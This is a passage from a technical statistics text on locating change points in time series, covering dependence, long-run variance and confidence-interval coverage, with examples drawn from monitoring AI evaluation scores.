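That last argument may be weaker than it looks, because the interval seems to extend further in the wrong direction. The estimated change comes after the middle of the record, where the plain CUSUM tends to give dates that are too early, so by the paper's own formula the interval should extend further forward than back. The published interval extends ten years back and four years forward, and the intervals for the other seven stations, where the change also comes in the second half, are also longer on the earlier side. If the calculation swapped the two sides, the correct interval for Gayndah would run from 1958 to 1972, which includes 1968. Nobody knows the true date, so we can't tell from the temperature data which method is more accurate, only that changing the number of components can move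 the estimated date by fifteen years.

### When component methods do better

Noise orthogonal to the change stops affecting the estimate only in the limit, and in a short series it can make the estimate much worse. In the two-category example, where the averages move apart by 1 point each after run 50 of 100, the limit formula gives a margin of ±5.5 runs. Without noise, the CUSUM would peak at a norm of about 35. But the judge's varying strictness gives the CUSUM a standard deviation of about 22 at that run in the shared direction, easily enough to move the peak. In the direction of the change, the standard deviation is only 5. A method that keeps both components and divides each by its own variance benefits from the smaller noise in that direction, because the shared noise then has no more influence than the rest.

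Aue, Rice and Sönmez found something similar when they compared how often each test detected a change. When the noise variance fell quickly from one shape to the next and the change was spread over twenty shapes, the component tests improved as they included more components, and eventually beat the whole-curve test. In *Fully Functional Weighted Testing for Abrupt and Gradual Location Changes*, Kirch, Ranošová and Wendler (2026) also prefer components when the variances decline rapidly or the change lies mostly along the first few components.

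Torgovitski points out that keeping a large number of components to be safe makes the estimated date unstable, because the later ones have variances close to zero and dividing by an estimate of such a variance can magnify a trivial fluctuation. One remedy is to stop dividing by the variances and include every component, which gives a whole-curve estimator again. His version divides ‖S_k‖ by √(k(n−k)), up to a constant, as least squares does for single scores. He shows that the estimated position converges to θ, but does not give a rate.

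Kirch and colleagues compromise by keeping every component but adding the largest variance to each component's own variance before dividing. This keeps every divisor away from zero and limits a quiet component's weight in the squared statistic to twice that of the noisiest one. They developed the method to test whether a change happened, and do not study how accurately it would estimate when the change happened.

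The main source of shared noise in an evaluation series is often something the team can measure. For example, if changes in a judge's strictness shift all the scores together, the team could have the judge regrade a fixed set of old answers in every run and subtract any shift in those grades from the new scores. This would remove the noise before either kind of method is applied.

### Other distances between distributions

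The L² distance is only one way to compare distributions. *On the Weak Convergence of the Function-Indexed Sequential Empirical Process* (2024) describes a general approach that measures the distance between the distribution of all observations up to a candidate date and the distribution of all those after it. This can be the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between the distribution functions, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Ben Hariz and colleagues' 1/n rate holds for a broad family of such distances, even when runs are correlated.

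In the harm example, the Kolmogorov distance is 0.8. The simplest Wasserstein distance, the average movement per answer, is 3.2, because 80% of the answers move by 2 points and 20% move by 8. If the worst answers had risen only to 3 instead of 10, the update would be far less dangerous, but the Kolmogorov distance would still be 0.8. The squared L² distance would fall only from 1.6 to 1.32, because most of it comes from the answers that became harmless. The Wasserstein distance would fall from 3.2 to 1.8. A team that cares mainly about severe harm may therefore prefer a Wasserstein distance or, if it knows in advance which threshold matters, the share of answers above it.

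The energy distance compares the average gap between scores from different distributions with the average gap between scores from the same one. For single scores it equals twice the squared L² distance between the distribution functions, so it is 3.2 in the harm example. Its advantage is that it also works for more complicated observations. *On changepoint detection in functional data using empirical energy distance* (2023) applies it to series in which each observation is a curve, and proves that the estimated change location is consistent.

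An analyst can also treat each run's distribution as a single observation instead of pooling the scores. *Detecting Multiple Change Points in Distributional Sequences* (2023) does this with monitoring data from a bridge, using the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart two distributions are. With the L² distance and runs of equal size, the two approaches give the same estimated date, because a pooled distribution function is the average of the daily ones, but they differ in the error the analyst should expect.

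### The cost of a small sample in each run

Kutta and Kokoszka (2025), in *Monitoring of functional time series*, explain where that difference comes from. A team can only estimate the distribution of a model's scores from a sample of answers. If the distribution itself also varies from run to run, as it would if the judge's strictness varied, this adds a second source of randomness. A method that assumes one fixed distribution before the change and another after it ignores this second source, so its error margins will be too narrow.

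Collecting more answers per run reduces only the sampling noise. Kutta and Kokoszka simulated normal densities whose means varied uniformly between 0 and 1 from one period to the next, and drew 30 observations from each density. The variance of those means is about 0.083, and sampling adds only about 0.011 to the variance of a period's average, so even unlimited draws would remove little more than a tenth of the total variance. A team whose results vary this way would gain more by measuring more often, provided that the variation in nearby runs is not strongly correlated.

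Another drawback of densities is that 30 draws have to be smoothed into a curve, which blurs its features. But if the amount of smoothing is fixed, every run has the same blur, so a change remains visible unless the smoothing is heavy enough to erase the difference. Kutta and Kokoszka's procedure, which monitors new data as they arrive and does not date past changes, gave false alarms in 4.6 to 6.6 per cent of simulated series, close to the intended 5 per cent. When they applied it to the five-minute returns of four US investment funds during 2009, it detected changes in the finance, energy and industry funds but not in the consumer staples fund. The returns visibly became less spread out, a kind of change that an average can miss.

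Estimating a distribution function does not require smoothing. The share of sampled answers that score x or less is an unbiased estimate of F(x), even if the run contains only one answer. A small sample makes each estimated curve noisier but doesn't bias it.

Smoothing is unavoidable when each run gives only a few noisy points on a curve, for example when a team models harm as a smooth function of prompt length and sends a few prompts of random length each day. *Change-point Detection for Sparse and Dense Functional Data in General Dimensions* (Madrid Padilla, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows how the location error depends on the number of runs, n, and the number of points per run, m. For a fixed change in a smooth curve, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error stays bounded if m is at least n^(1/4), and otherwise grows like n^(1/5)/m^(4/5). That threshold is only about 3 points per run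 for 100 runs and 10 for 10,000, up to constants that the rate leaves out. With a single point per run, the error grows about two and a half times from 100 runs to 10,000. It still shrinks as a fraction of the series length, so even one prompt a day is eventually enough to locate a change in the whole curve.

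## Does serial dependence slow the estimator down?

For a change of fixed size, positive correlation between runs doesn't slow the rate at which the estimated position θ improves as the series gets longer. The location error stays within a bounded number of runs under weak dependence, and even under long memory. But correlation makes averages less precise, so the bound can be much larger than with independent runs. For a small change under long memory, it can exceed the length of any series a team could collect.

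### A definition of weak dependence

Aue and colleagues take their definition of weak dependence from Hörmann and Kokoszka (2010), in *Weakly dependent functional data*. It treats the noise in each run as the product of independent random shocks, one for that run and one for every earlier run:

ε_i = g(u_i, u_{i−1}, u_{i−2}, …).

The shock u_i is whatever is new on run i, and the function g, which is the same for every run, determines how long old shocks continue to matter. To measure this, keep the latest m shocks and replace all the older ones with an independent copy, meaning fresh draws from the same distribution. The result, ε_i^(m), is the noise that run i would have had with the same recent past but a different distant past. Its typical distance from the actual noise is

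d_m = (E‖ε_i − ε_i^(m)‖^p)^(1/p).

For single scores with p = 2, this is the root mean square difference. The series is L^p-m-approximable if the sum d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + … is finite. Aue and colleagues need this for some p greater than 2.

A first-order autoregression easily satisfies this condition. In the earlier example, each day's noise is half of the previous day's plus a fresh random part, and its standard deviation is 3 points. Replacing the distant past changes today's noise by (1/2)^m times the difference between two independent values from m days ago, so for p = 2 the distance is 3√2/2^m. That is about 2.1 points for m = 1, 0.13 for m = 5 and 0.004 for m = 10, and the distances for all m ≥ 1 sum to about 4.2. Hörmann and Kokoszka do the same calculation for curves, with a linear operator of norm less than 1 in place of 1/2.

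An older approach, strong mixing, instead measures how strongly any event in the past can be associated with any event in the distant future. This can rule out harmless processes. Suppose each new shock in the autoregression is a coin flip, worth 0 or 1. Today's value is then the latest flip, plus half the one before, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on, so its binary digits are the past flips. After 50 runs a flip contributes less than a trillionth of a point, but someone with infinitely precise measurements could still recover it. The process therefore fails strong mixing, as Hörmann and Kokoszka note, although it satisfies their own condition. Locating a change in the mean depends on the size of the old shocks' effect, which is negligible here.

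Long-memory processes fail the condition. The altered noise ε_m^(m) shares no shocks with ε_0, so the two are independent, and any correlation between run 0 and run m comes from the difference between ε_m and ε_m^(m). The correlation therefore can't exceed d_m (with p = 2) divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the distances had a finite sum, the correlations would too, but under long memory the sum of the correlations is infinite.

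One such process is a weighted sum of past shocks in which the shock from j runs ago has weight (1 + j)^(−3/4). Its correlations fall like m^(−1/2) and its distances d_m like m^(−1/4), so halving the influence of the distant past takes sixteen times as many runs. In the autoregression, it takes one more run.

### A bounded error under weak dependence

The argument about the two random walks needs only a small change under weak dependence, because the drift is the same. In the autoregressive example, the noise accumulated over m runs is typically about √(27m) points, compared with √(9m) for independent runs with the same variance. The noise still grows like √m, more slowly than the drift, so the drift exceeds it after a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the series. That number is larger than for independent runs, because the larger long-run variance replaces the variance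 of a single run.

Aue and colleagues' limit theorem for a fixed change holds for any series of curves whose noise satisfies the condition above, so the estimator's error is still O_P(1) runs.

The same pattern appears in simulations of fairly short series. Gerstenberger used noise in which 40% of each value carried over to the next, and shifted the mean halfway through by one standard deviation of the new noise added at each step. Multiplying her reported standard deviations of θ by the length of the series gives an error of about 6 runs with 50 observations, 9 with 100, and 10 with 200 and 500. The last figure is rough because she rounds to two decimals. The error is smallest in the shortest series, probably because 50 observations leave little room for a large error.

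The result holds under more than one definition of dependence. Gerstenberger proves that, for small changes of size δ, the error of her rank-based estimator scales as 1/δ² under near epoch dependence, which requires recent values of an underlying process to nearly determine the current observation. The coefficients that measure this dependence must decay fast enough for their weighted sum to be finite.

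### Long memory

Kokoszka and Leipus (1998), in *Change-point in the mean of dependent observations*, proved that CUSUM-type estimators are consistent under weak assumptions about dependence, so the estimated θ converges to the true θ. They also derived rates of convergence, which, according to Ben Hariz and colleagues, get worse as the dependence gets stronger. This would suggest that long memory slows the estimator down.

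But a rate of this kind is only an upper bound on the error, and the true error may shrink faster. Ben Hariz and Wylie (2005) showed in *Convergence rates for estimating a change-point with long-range dependent sequences* that it does. For a fixed shift in the mean, the error in θ is O_P(1/n) provided the correlations are bounded by some negative power of the distance between runs, however slowly that power decays.

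Ben Hariz and colleagues extended this in 2007 from means to whole distributions. For each candidate run, they take the difference between the empirical distributions up to that run and after it, damp it near the ends of the series as described earlier, and measure its size with a seminorm N. The estimate is the candidate with the largest result. A seminorm works like a norm but can be zero for a nonzero difference. The absolute difference in means, for example, is zero for the harm-scale update, which left the average unchanged. The theorem requires N to be positive for the actual change, so the analyst still has to choose a seminorm that is sensitive to it.

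Their assumption about dependence concerns the functions that N uses to compare distributions. For a comparison of means there is just one, f(x) = x. For distribution functions there is one for each threshold, equal to 1 if the score is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For every such f and every pair of runs m apart, they assume

|corr(f(X_i), f(X_{i+m}))| ≤ C·m^(−ρ)

for some constants C and ρ > 0. If ρ is greater than 1, the correlations have a finite sum. If ρ is 1 or less they need not, so the assumption allows long memory. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, for instance, runs 100 days apart may have a correlation of 0.1, and runs 10,000 days apart a correlation of 0.01.

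The correlations may also change over time, as long as they stay under this bound. The noise could be strongly correlated in the first month and independent afterwards, or the change itself could alter the dependence. L^p-m-approximability doesn't allow this because it requires a stationary process. Ben Hariz and colleagues stress that this flexibility is useful in practice because it is usually very hard to check whether the dependence is stationary. The scores must still have one distribution before the change and one after it. If a team doubled its number of prompts partway through, the scores would become less variable, which strictly speaking would violate this condition.

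Some processes, such as random walks, violate even this assumption. In a random walk, each run's noise is the previous run's noise plus a new random term. Two runs a fixed distance apart become almost perfectly correlated as the walk continues, so no bound of the form C·m^(−ρ) can hold. The noise alone would then produce lasting shifts in level, which could easily hide a single change in the mean. Whether evaluation series come close to a random walk is an empirical question.

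The generality has a cost. Ben Hariz and colleagues prove a rate but not a limiting distribution, so their theorem gives no confidence interval.

### Why the rate survives

Ben Hariz and colleagues explain the result by two effects that cancel. Stronger dependence makes the noise in the CUSUM larger, which makes the peak harder to find, but also smoother, so the noise varies less near the true change and the peak is easier to find.

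An extreme case shows why smoothness helps. If a judge were one point too strict on every run, the noise would be perfectly correlated, but the CUSUM would contain none of it, because S_k compares the running total with the overall average and the constant error would cancel.

For long memory with ρ below 1, the sum of m consecutive noise terms has a standard deviation of about σ·m^(1−ρ/2), ignoring constants, instead of σ√m. With ρ = 0.5 and a series of 10,000 runs, the standard deviation of the noise summed over the whole series is about 1,000σ, ten times what it would be with independent runs. Over the ten runs next to the change point, it is 5.6σ instead of 3.2σ, less than twice as large. Long memory therefore increases the local fluctuations, but by much less than it increases the total noise. Ben Hariz and colleagues describe the local fluctuations as becoming smaller, which is true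 only relative to the total noise.

What matters for the rate is that the noise accumulated over those ten runs doesn't depend on n. The drift over m runs, mθ|δ|, exceeds the accumulated noise, σ·m^(1−ρ/2), when

m > (σ/(θ|δ|))^(2/ρ).

Because n doesn't appear here, the error in runs stays bounded when the change size is fixed, so the error in θ is of order 1/n. If we based the error rate on the noise in the whole CUSUM, we would greatly overestimate it, getting n^(−1/4) when ρ = 0.5.

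To turn the local argument into a proof, Ben Hariz and Wylie first use Kokoszka and Leipus's consistency result to rule out candidates far from the change. They then group the remaining candidates by their distance from the change: 1 to 2 runs, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on. For candidates about 2^j runs away, the probability that the noise overcomes the drift is at most a constant times (σ²/δ²)·2^(−jρ). These probabilities have a finite sum for every positive ρ, so the chance of an error larger than x runs tends to zero as x grows, however long the series.

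The proof bounds the probability that the error exceeds x runs, but this bound falls only like x^(−ρ), so this guarantee can be weak. Halving the bound requires doubling x when ρ is 1, quadrupling it when ρ is 0.5, and multiplying it by 32 when ρ is 0.2. The true probabilities may well be much lower, since the bound uses only the variance of the noise.

Betken (2016), in *Change point estimation based on Wilcoxon tests*, reached the same rate for a rank-based estimator under long memory. She also simulated the plain CUSUM with long-memory normal noise. Each setting used 500 series of 600 observations, with the change after observation 300. The results below are standard deviations of the estimated change point, in observations. The change size is in standard deviations of the noise, and a smaller ρ means stronger dependence.

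| Change size | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 64 | 84 | 98 |
| 1 | 9 | 21 | 42 | 52 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 8.2 |

All of these settings have the same 1/n rate, but for a change of one standard deviation the error is more than five times as large at ρ = 0.2 as at ρ = 0.8. Most of this difference comes from occasional large errors. At ρ = 0.2, the middle half of the estimates lay between observations 290 and 311, even though their standard deviation was 52. For a change of two standard deviations, at least half of the estimates were exactly right at every level of dependence.

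### Small changes

The cancellation stops when the change size shrinks as the series grows. Let b be the size of the change as measured by the seminorm, which for a shift in the mean is |δ| in standard deviations of the noise. When N compares a single mean or a weighted collection of moments, Ben Hariz and colleagues prove that the error in runs is at most of order b^(−2/ρ) under long memory, and of order b^(−2) up to a logarithmic factor when ρ is at least 1. The formula for m above already contains this result. If the change is fixed, b^(−2/ρ) is a constant and does not affect the rate, but if b varies, it determines the error.

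| Dependence | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Long memory, ρ = 0.8 | 1 | 6 | 316 |
| Long memory, ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 10,000 |
| Long memory, ρ = 0.2 | 1 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

These figures leave out constants, so they show how the error scales but can't be used as error margins for a particular series. For a change a tenth the size of the noise, going from weak dependence to ρ = 0.5 raises the scale of the error from 100 runs to 10,000. With one run a day, that is an increase from about three months to about 27 years.

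Betken derives the limiting distribution of her estimator for small changes, which shows that the error does grow like b^(−2/ρ), apart from slowly varying factors. The worsening rate of Kokoszka and Leipus, by contrast, is only a limitation of the proof. Betken's limit has the same form as for independent runs, a random path minus a triangular drift, but with fractional Brownian motion in place of ordinary Brownian motion. Its movement over a stretch of length v has a standard deviation of v^(1−ρ/2) instead of √v, and movements over successive stretches are positively correlated, so the path can stay above the drift for longer. She notes that Horváth and Kokoszka found a very similar limit in 1997 for the CUSUM with normally distributed noise.

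The same quantity determines whether the estimator of θ converges. Ben Hariz and colleagues require b·n^(ρ/2) to tend to infinity, so n has to be much larger than b^(−2/ρ). With a year of daily runs, again ignoring constants, the change has to be well above 0.05 standard deviations under weak dependence and well above 0.23 when ρ is 0.5.

For whole distribution functions, their upper bound for small changes is looser because it includes an extra factor for the number of functions needed to approximate all the thresholds. With the Kolmogorov distance, that number grows roughly like 1/b, so the bound becomes about b^(−4/ρ). The extra factor may only reflect the method of proof, since they don't show that the error gets that large. For a fixed change the factor is constant, so the 1/n rate still holds.

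### How long a series the rate needs

To check the rate for fixed changes, Ben Hariz and colleagues simulated a change that keeps the mean and variance the same but switches the long tail of the distribution from high values to low ones. They generated correlated normal values Y_i with mean zero and variance 1, and used Y_i² − 1 before the change and 1 − Y_i² after it. They located the change with the Kolmogorov distance and with the L¹ distance, which averages the absolute gap between the two distribution functions. The dependence ranged from none to ρ = 0.4, with intermediate levels at ρ = 1.5, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Series lengths ran from 1,000 to 7,000, with 10,000 simulated sequences for each level of dependence.

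If the rate holds, n times the mean absolute error in θ should level off as the series gets longer. It did, but stronger dependence required longer series. The paper explains that the largest correction to the limit is about n^(−ρ/2) times the main term. For ρ = 1, this ratio is 0.03 with 1,000 runs. For ρ = 0.4, it is 0.25 with 1,000 runs and still 0.17 with 7,000, and it would take about 30 million runs to reach 0.03.

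Betken found similar results with her rank-based estimator, simulating 5,000 series for each setting, with lengths from 1,000 to 20,000 observations. The mean absolute error clearly approached a constant for ρ = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, but converged more slowly for ρ = 0.2. At one run a day, even 1,000 observations would take almost three years to collect. Neither set of simulations shows that the rate is a good guide for a series of a hundred runs under long memory.

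It can also be hard to tell whether a series has long memory, because a shift in the mean produces similar correlations. Suppose the noise is independent and the mean moves by one standard deviation halfway through. If an analyst subtracts a single overall average, the correlation between runs one day apart will be about 0.2, and it will be almost the same for runs ten days apart if the series is much longer than ten days. The shift alone causes these correlations, but they look like dependence that fades very slowly.

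Researchers have disagreed about whether the mean of the Northern Hemisphere's monthly temperatures changed between 1854 and 1989. Betken's estimator and the CUSUM both put a change at about June 1924. Betken cites earlier work by Wang suggesting that a stationary long-memory process with no change could have produced the apparent trend. Shao, and Betken with Wendler, applied tests that allow for long memory and still rejected a constant mean. Shao estimated the date as October 1924, only four months after Betken's estimate, so the methods agree closely on the date despite the disagreement about whether a change occurred.

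## How much wider does dependence make the error bound?

Weak dependence changes the constant in the location error but not the rate. When runs are independent and the shift has a small size δ, the typical error is σ²/δ² runs, where σ² is the variance of one run. When runs are correlated, σ² is replaced by the long-run variance, which can easily be several times larger, and the margin of error grows by the same factor.

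### The long-run variance

Let γ_h be the covariance between the noise in two runs h apart, so that γ_0 is the variance σ² of a single run. The variance of a sum adds up the covariances of all pairs of terms. Among m consecutive runs there are m − h pairs at distance h, and each pair counts twice, so

Var(ε_1 + … + ε_m) = mγ_0 + 2(m − 1)γ_1 + 2(m − 2)γ_2 + … + 2γ_{m−1}.

Dividing by m and letting m grow gives the long-run variance:

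σ_LR² = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + γ_2 + γ_3 + …).

Over a long stretch of m runs next to the change, the accumulated noise therefore has a variance of about mσ_LR² instead of mσ².

In a first-order autoregression, a fraction φ of each run's noise carries over to the next, and γ_h is σ²φ^h. The covariances form a geometric series with the sum σ²φ/(1−φ), which gives

σ_LR² = σ² × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

The factor is 3 for φ = 0.5 and 9 for φ = 0.8, relative to an independent series whose single runs are equally noisy. Some simulation studies instead fix the variance of the fresh random part, so a larger φ also makes each run noisier. The long-run variance is 1/(1−φ)² times the variance of the fresh part, which is 4 times for φ = 0.5 and 25 times for φ = 0.8.

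With independent runs of 200 questions, the 95 per cent margin for locating a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 76% halfway through a long series was ±5.5 runs. Multiplying this by the factor gives the margins below. The last column shows how often an interval of ±5.5 runs, which ignores the correlation, would contain the true change point (its coverage), calculated from Bai's exact formula for the distribution of the error.

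| Carry-over φ | Factor (1+φ)/(1−φ) | Correct 95% margin | Coverage of ±5.5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | ±1.8 runs | 99.9% |
| 0 | 1 | ±5.5 runs | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | ±8.3 runs | 89% |
| 0.5 | 3 | ±16.5 runs | 74% |
| 0.6 | 4 | ±22 runs | 66% |
| 0.8 | 9 | ±50 runs | 45% |

Negative correlation narrows the margin because a low run tends to follow a high one, so their errors partly cancel. This could happen if a team draws its questions without replacement from a fixed pool, since a day with many hard questions leaves easier ones for later.

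These are large-sample figures, and they are slightly off for a change this large. When noise is correlated, the variance of a sum takes many runs to approach its long-run value per run. With φ = 0.8, a sum of ten runs has a variance of 5.4σ² per run, compared with 9σ² in the long run. The true margins for positive φ are therefore probably a little smaller than in the table, and the margin for negative φ a little larger.

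In a record of 100 runs, a margin of ±50 runs rules out almost nothing. At φ = 0.8 the change would also be hard to detect. Without noise, the CUSUM peaked at 3.5 in units of σ√n, but a valid test has to replace σ with σ_LR, which is three times as large. This reduces the peak to 1.2, below the 5 per cent threshold of 1.36.

Simulations agree well with these calculations. Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series*, simulated series of 500 observations in which a third of the noise carried over from each observation to the next, so the factor is 2. The mean shifted by two standard deviations a third of the way through. Nominal 95 per cent intervals based on the ordinary variance contained the true change point 81.4 per cent of the time and had an average length of 8.1 observations. Those based on the long-run variance contained it 93.0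 per cent of the time and had an average length of 18.1. These rates count only the series in which the method detected the change. For a factor of 2 and a change in the middle, Bai's formula predicts 84 per cent coverage for intervals based on the ordinary variance. Because more data does not correct a wrong variance, doubling the length of the series raised the coverage of these intervals only to 84.8 per cent.

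### More questions or more runs

When each run draws fresh, independent questions, any correlation between runs has to come from something that persists from one day to the next, such as the strictness of a judge model. Sampling more questions does not reduce this noise.

Suppose the judge's strictness moves the pass rate up and down with a standard deviation of 2 points and a carry-over of 0.8. The variance of this movement is 0.0004, or 0.0036 after multiplying by the factor of 9. Adding the sampling variance of 0.0008 gives a long-run variance of 0.0044 and a margin of ±30 runs. If the team asks 800 questions a day instead of 200, the sampling variance falls to 0.0002, but the margin only falls to ±26 runs. With independent runs, the extra questions would have reduced the margin from ±5.5 to ±1.4.

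Splitting the 200 questions between two sessions a day doesn't help either. The judge's strictness has less time to change between sessions, so the carry-over rises to about 0.89 and the factor to about 18. That doubles the judge's contribution to the margin in sessions, but sessions are twice as frequent, so its contribution in days stays the same. Measuring the judge's shifts on a fixed set of old answers and subtracting them would help more.

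### Curves

For curves, the long-run variance becomes a function of two points. Aue and colleagues define the long-run covariance as

C(t, t′) = … + Cov(ε_0(t), ε_{−1}(t′)) + Cov(ε_0(t), ε_0(t′)) + Cov(ε_0(t), ε_1(t′)) + …,

which adds the covariance between the noise at point t in one run and at point t′ in every other run, as well as in the same run. In their theorem for small changes, the variance that sets the scale of the error is

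σ_δ² = ∬ C(t, t′) δ(t) δ(t′) dt dt′ / ‖δ‖²,

the long-run variance of the noise along the direction of the change. The scaled error ‖δ‖²(k̂ − k*) then behaves in a long series like the position of the maximum of σ_δW(x) minus the same triangular drift as for single scores.

Correlation in other directions therefore does not widen the interval, at least in the limit. In the example with medical and coding prompts, the noise had a variance of 19 in the direction in which the two averages move together, 18 of it from the judge's strictness, and a variance of 1 in the direction in which they move apart. If half of the judge's deviation carries over from one run to the next, the judge's part triples to 54, so the long-run variance is 55 in the first direction and still 1 in the second.

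If both averages rise by 4 points halfway through the series, the correlation widens the margin from ±6.5 runs to ±19. If one rises by 4 and the other falls by 4, the correlation has no effect, and the margin stays below one run.

An analyst who doesn't trust the estimated direction of the change can use an upper bound on σ_δ² instead. Aue and colleagues point out that σ_δ² can't exceed the largest eigenvalue of the long-run covariance, which is the long-run variance in the noisiest direction and equals 55 here. Substituting this value gives a safe interval for any change, but for the change in opposite directions the interval would be 55 times wider than necessary.

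Methods that reduce each curve to components need the long-run covariance too. Torgovitski computes the components from this covariance instead of the ordinary one, and divides each component's squared CUSUM by that component's long-run variance. Dividing by the ordinary variance would give slow-moving noise too much weight. In the example, the CUSUM along the shared direction would count almost three times as much as it should.

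### Building the interval

None of these quantities is known in advance. Aue and colleagues estimate them from the series in five steps.

1. Find the run k̂ at which the norm of the CUSUM is largest, and estimate θ by k̂/n.
2. Average the runs up to k̂ and the runs after it. The difference between the two averages estimates the change δ.
3. Subtract from every run the average of its own segment. The residuals estimate the noise.
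4. Estimate the long-run covariance from the residuals, and from it the variance σ_δ² along the estimated change.
5. Insert these estimates into the limiting distribution, find its 2.5 and 97.5 per cent quantiles, and divide them by the squared norm of the estimated change. Subtracting the upper value from k̂ gives the start of the interval, and subtracting the lower value gives the end.

The quantiles change sides in the last step because they describe the error in the estimate. If the estimate tends to be too early, the interval has to extend further after the estimate than before it.

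Step 4 is difficult because the sample covariances of the residuals, added up over every distance, always total exactly zero. The sum of all the products of residuals is the square of the sum of the residuals, and residuals from an average add up to zero. The analyst therefore has to give less weight to distant pairs and ignore very distant ones. Aue and colleagues use a lag window, which multiplies the covariance at distance ℓ by a weight that falls from 1 at ℓ = 0 to zero at a distance h, called the bandwidth. With the common Bartlett window, the weight is 1 − ℓ/h.

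### Choosing the bandwidth

A bandwidth h that is too small omits real correlation and makes the interval too short. Aue and colleagues' presented results use h = n^(1/4), which is about 3.2 for a hundred runs. With φ = 0.5, the weighted sum then gives a factor of only 1.9 instead of 3, even if every covariance in it is exact. With φ = 0.8, it gives 2.6 instead of 9. For the fall from 80% to 76%, the margin would be about ±10 runs instead of ±16.5 with φ = 0.5, and about ±14 instead of ±50 with φ = 0.8.

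A bandwidth of 10 would raise the two factors to 2.6 and 5.4, but the estimate of the long-run variance would have more random error. By the standard large-sample formula for the Bartlett window, the estimate's standard deviation is about √(4h/3n) times the long-run variance. For a hundred runs, that is about 21% with the smaller bandwidth and 37% with the larger one. The theory requires only that h tends to infinity more slowly than √n, so it does not determine which bandwidth to use for a given series.

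One solution is to choose the bandwidth from the data. Aue and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies a power of n by a constant estimated from the series, and the constant increases with the strength of the correlation. They compared this rule with three fixed bandwidths, n^(1/3), n^(1/4) and n^(1/5), using three windows. Under moderate correlation, the false-positive rate of their test at the 5 per cent level varied by at most 2 percentage points across these choices. They expected larger differences, and an advantage for the data-driven rule, as the correlation approached the level at which the series is no longer stationary.

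An analyst who believes the noise is a first-order autoregression can avoid the window by estimating φ and using the factor (1+φ)/(1−φ), but this factor is very sensitive to φ. If the true value is 0.5, estimates from a hundred runs will mostly lie between 0.33 and 0.67, which gives margins from ±11 to ±28 runs. If the true value is 0.8, the margins range from roughly ±29 to ±130 runs.

### If the change is left in the data

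Step 3 matters because a shift left in the residuals looks like persistent correlation. The shift adds θ(1−θ)δ(t)δ(t′) to the ordinary covariance and nearly the same amount to the covariance at every other short lag. With a Bartlett window, the long-run estimate therefore grows by about h times that amount.

For the fall from 80% to 76% in the middle of the series, θ(1−θ)δ² is 0.0004. With independent runs and a bandwidth of 10, the shift adds 0.004 to a true variance of 0.0008, so the estimate is six times too large and the margin is ±33 runs instead of ±5.5. This also makes the change harder to detect, because dividing by the inflated standard deviation reduces the noise-free peak for a hundred runs from 3.5 to 1.4, barely above the threshold of 1.36. A larger bandwidth, the remedy for strong correlation, inflates the estimate further.

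Subtracting the two segment averages solves the problem only if k̂ is close to the true change point. In *Optimal detection of general moment changes*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate the long-run variance from the central half of each segment, so that a small error in k̂ does not contaminate the estimate. They also estimate it separately before and after the change, in case the change alters the noise as well as the mean.

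### How often the intervals contain the true date

The intervals have large-sample guarantees, but simulations have tested them mainly under independence or weak dependence. Aue and colleagues illustrate their conservative intervals with 1,000 simulated series of 100 independent curves, but do not report coverage rates. When the change lay entirely along the noisiest shape, Aue and colleagues considered the intervals too wide to be of much practical use. They also tested detection on autoregressive curves, but the intervals may not be too wide for such data. If the bandwidth misses much of the correlation, the same formula can easily give an interval that is too narrow.

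Luo and colleagues developed their intervals for dependent data. Their method detects changes in means, variances and higher moments together, and they tested it on series of 1,200 observations, each with 100 variables and two changes. In one setting, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true change point in 95 of 100 series for each change. In the other, they contained it in 96 of 100.

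These results are good, but the test was easy. The correlation between successive observations was only 0.2 in the first setting and 0.1 in the second. In an autoregression with φ = 0.2, even an interval that ignores the dependence contains the true mean about 89 per cent of the time. The changes were also large enough that the worse of the two location errors averaged less than two observations. Their formula for the number of lags would give seven for a series of this length, which is more than enough for such weak correlation. At φ = 0.8, seven lags would recover only about half of the long-run variance.

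A second method from 2026 has no correction for dependence. Liu and Liu (2026), in *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis*, compare every observation in a window before a candidate date with every observation in a window after it, using either the size of each difference or only its sign. Using only the signs protects well against outliers. In one set of simulations, about a tenth of the observations were shifted up or down by five standard deviations. With windows of 80 observations, intervals based on signs covered the three true change points 92 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 77 per cent for intervals based on the size of the differences.

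But the theory behind these intervals assumes independent observations, and their variance estimates omit covariances between different times. In Liu and Liu's additional simulations, coverage was close to the nominal level under mild serial dependence and became less stable as the dependence increased from 0.2 to 0.6. This is to be expected, because in an autoregression that increase raises the long-run variance from 1.5 to 4 times the ordinary variance.

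They also applied the method to DNA copy numbers from bladder tumours, measured at 2,215 positions along the genome in 43 patients. After they removed the segment averages, neighbouring positions were still positively correlated, although the correlation faded quickly. They argue that the method is still practical for these data, partly because it finds many of the same change points as earlier methods. That agreement supports the locations of the change points but not the widths of the intervals. Many of the intervals are only one to three positions wide, which is probably too narrow because of the positive correlation.

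### Self-normalisation and the block bootstrap

Ignoring correlation harms detection even more than location. If φ is 0.5 and nothing has changed, a test that divides the CUSUM by the ordinary standard deviation and uses a threshold of 1.36 will report a change in about 57 per cent of long series instead of 5 per cent. If φ is 0.8, it will report one in 99 per cent. Statisticians have developed two ways to calibrate such tests without estimating the long-run variance directly.

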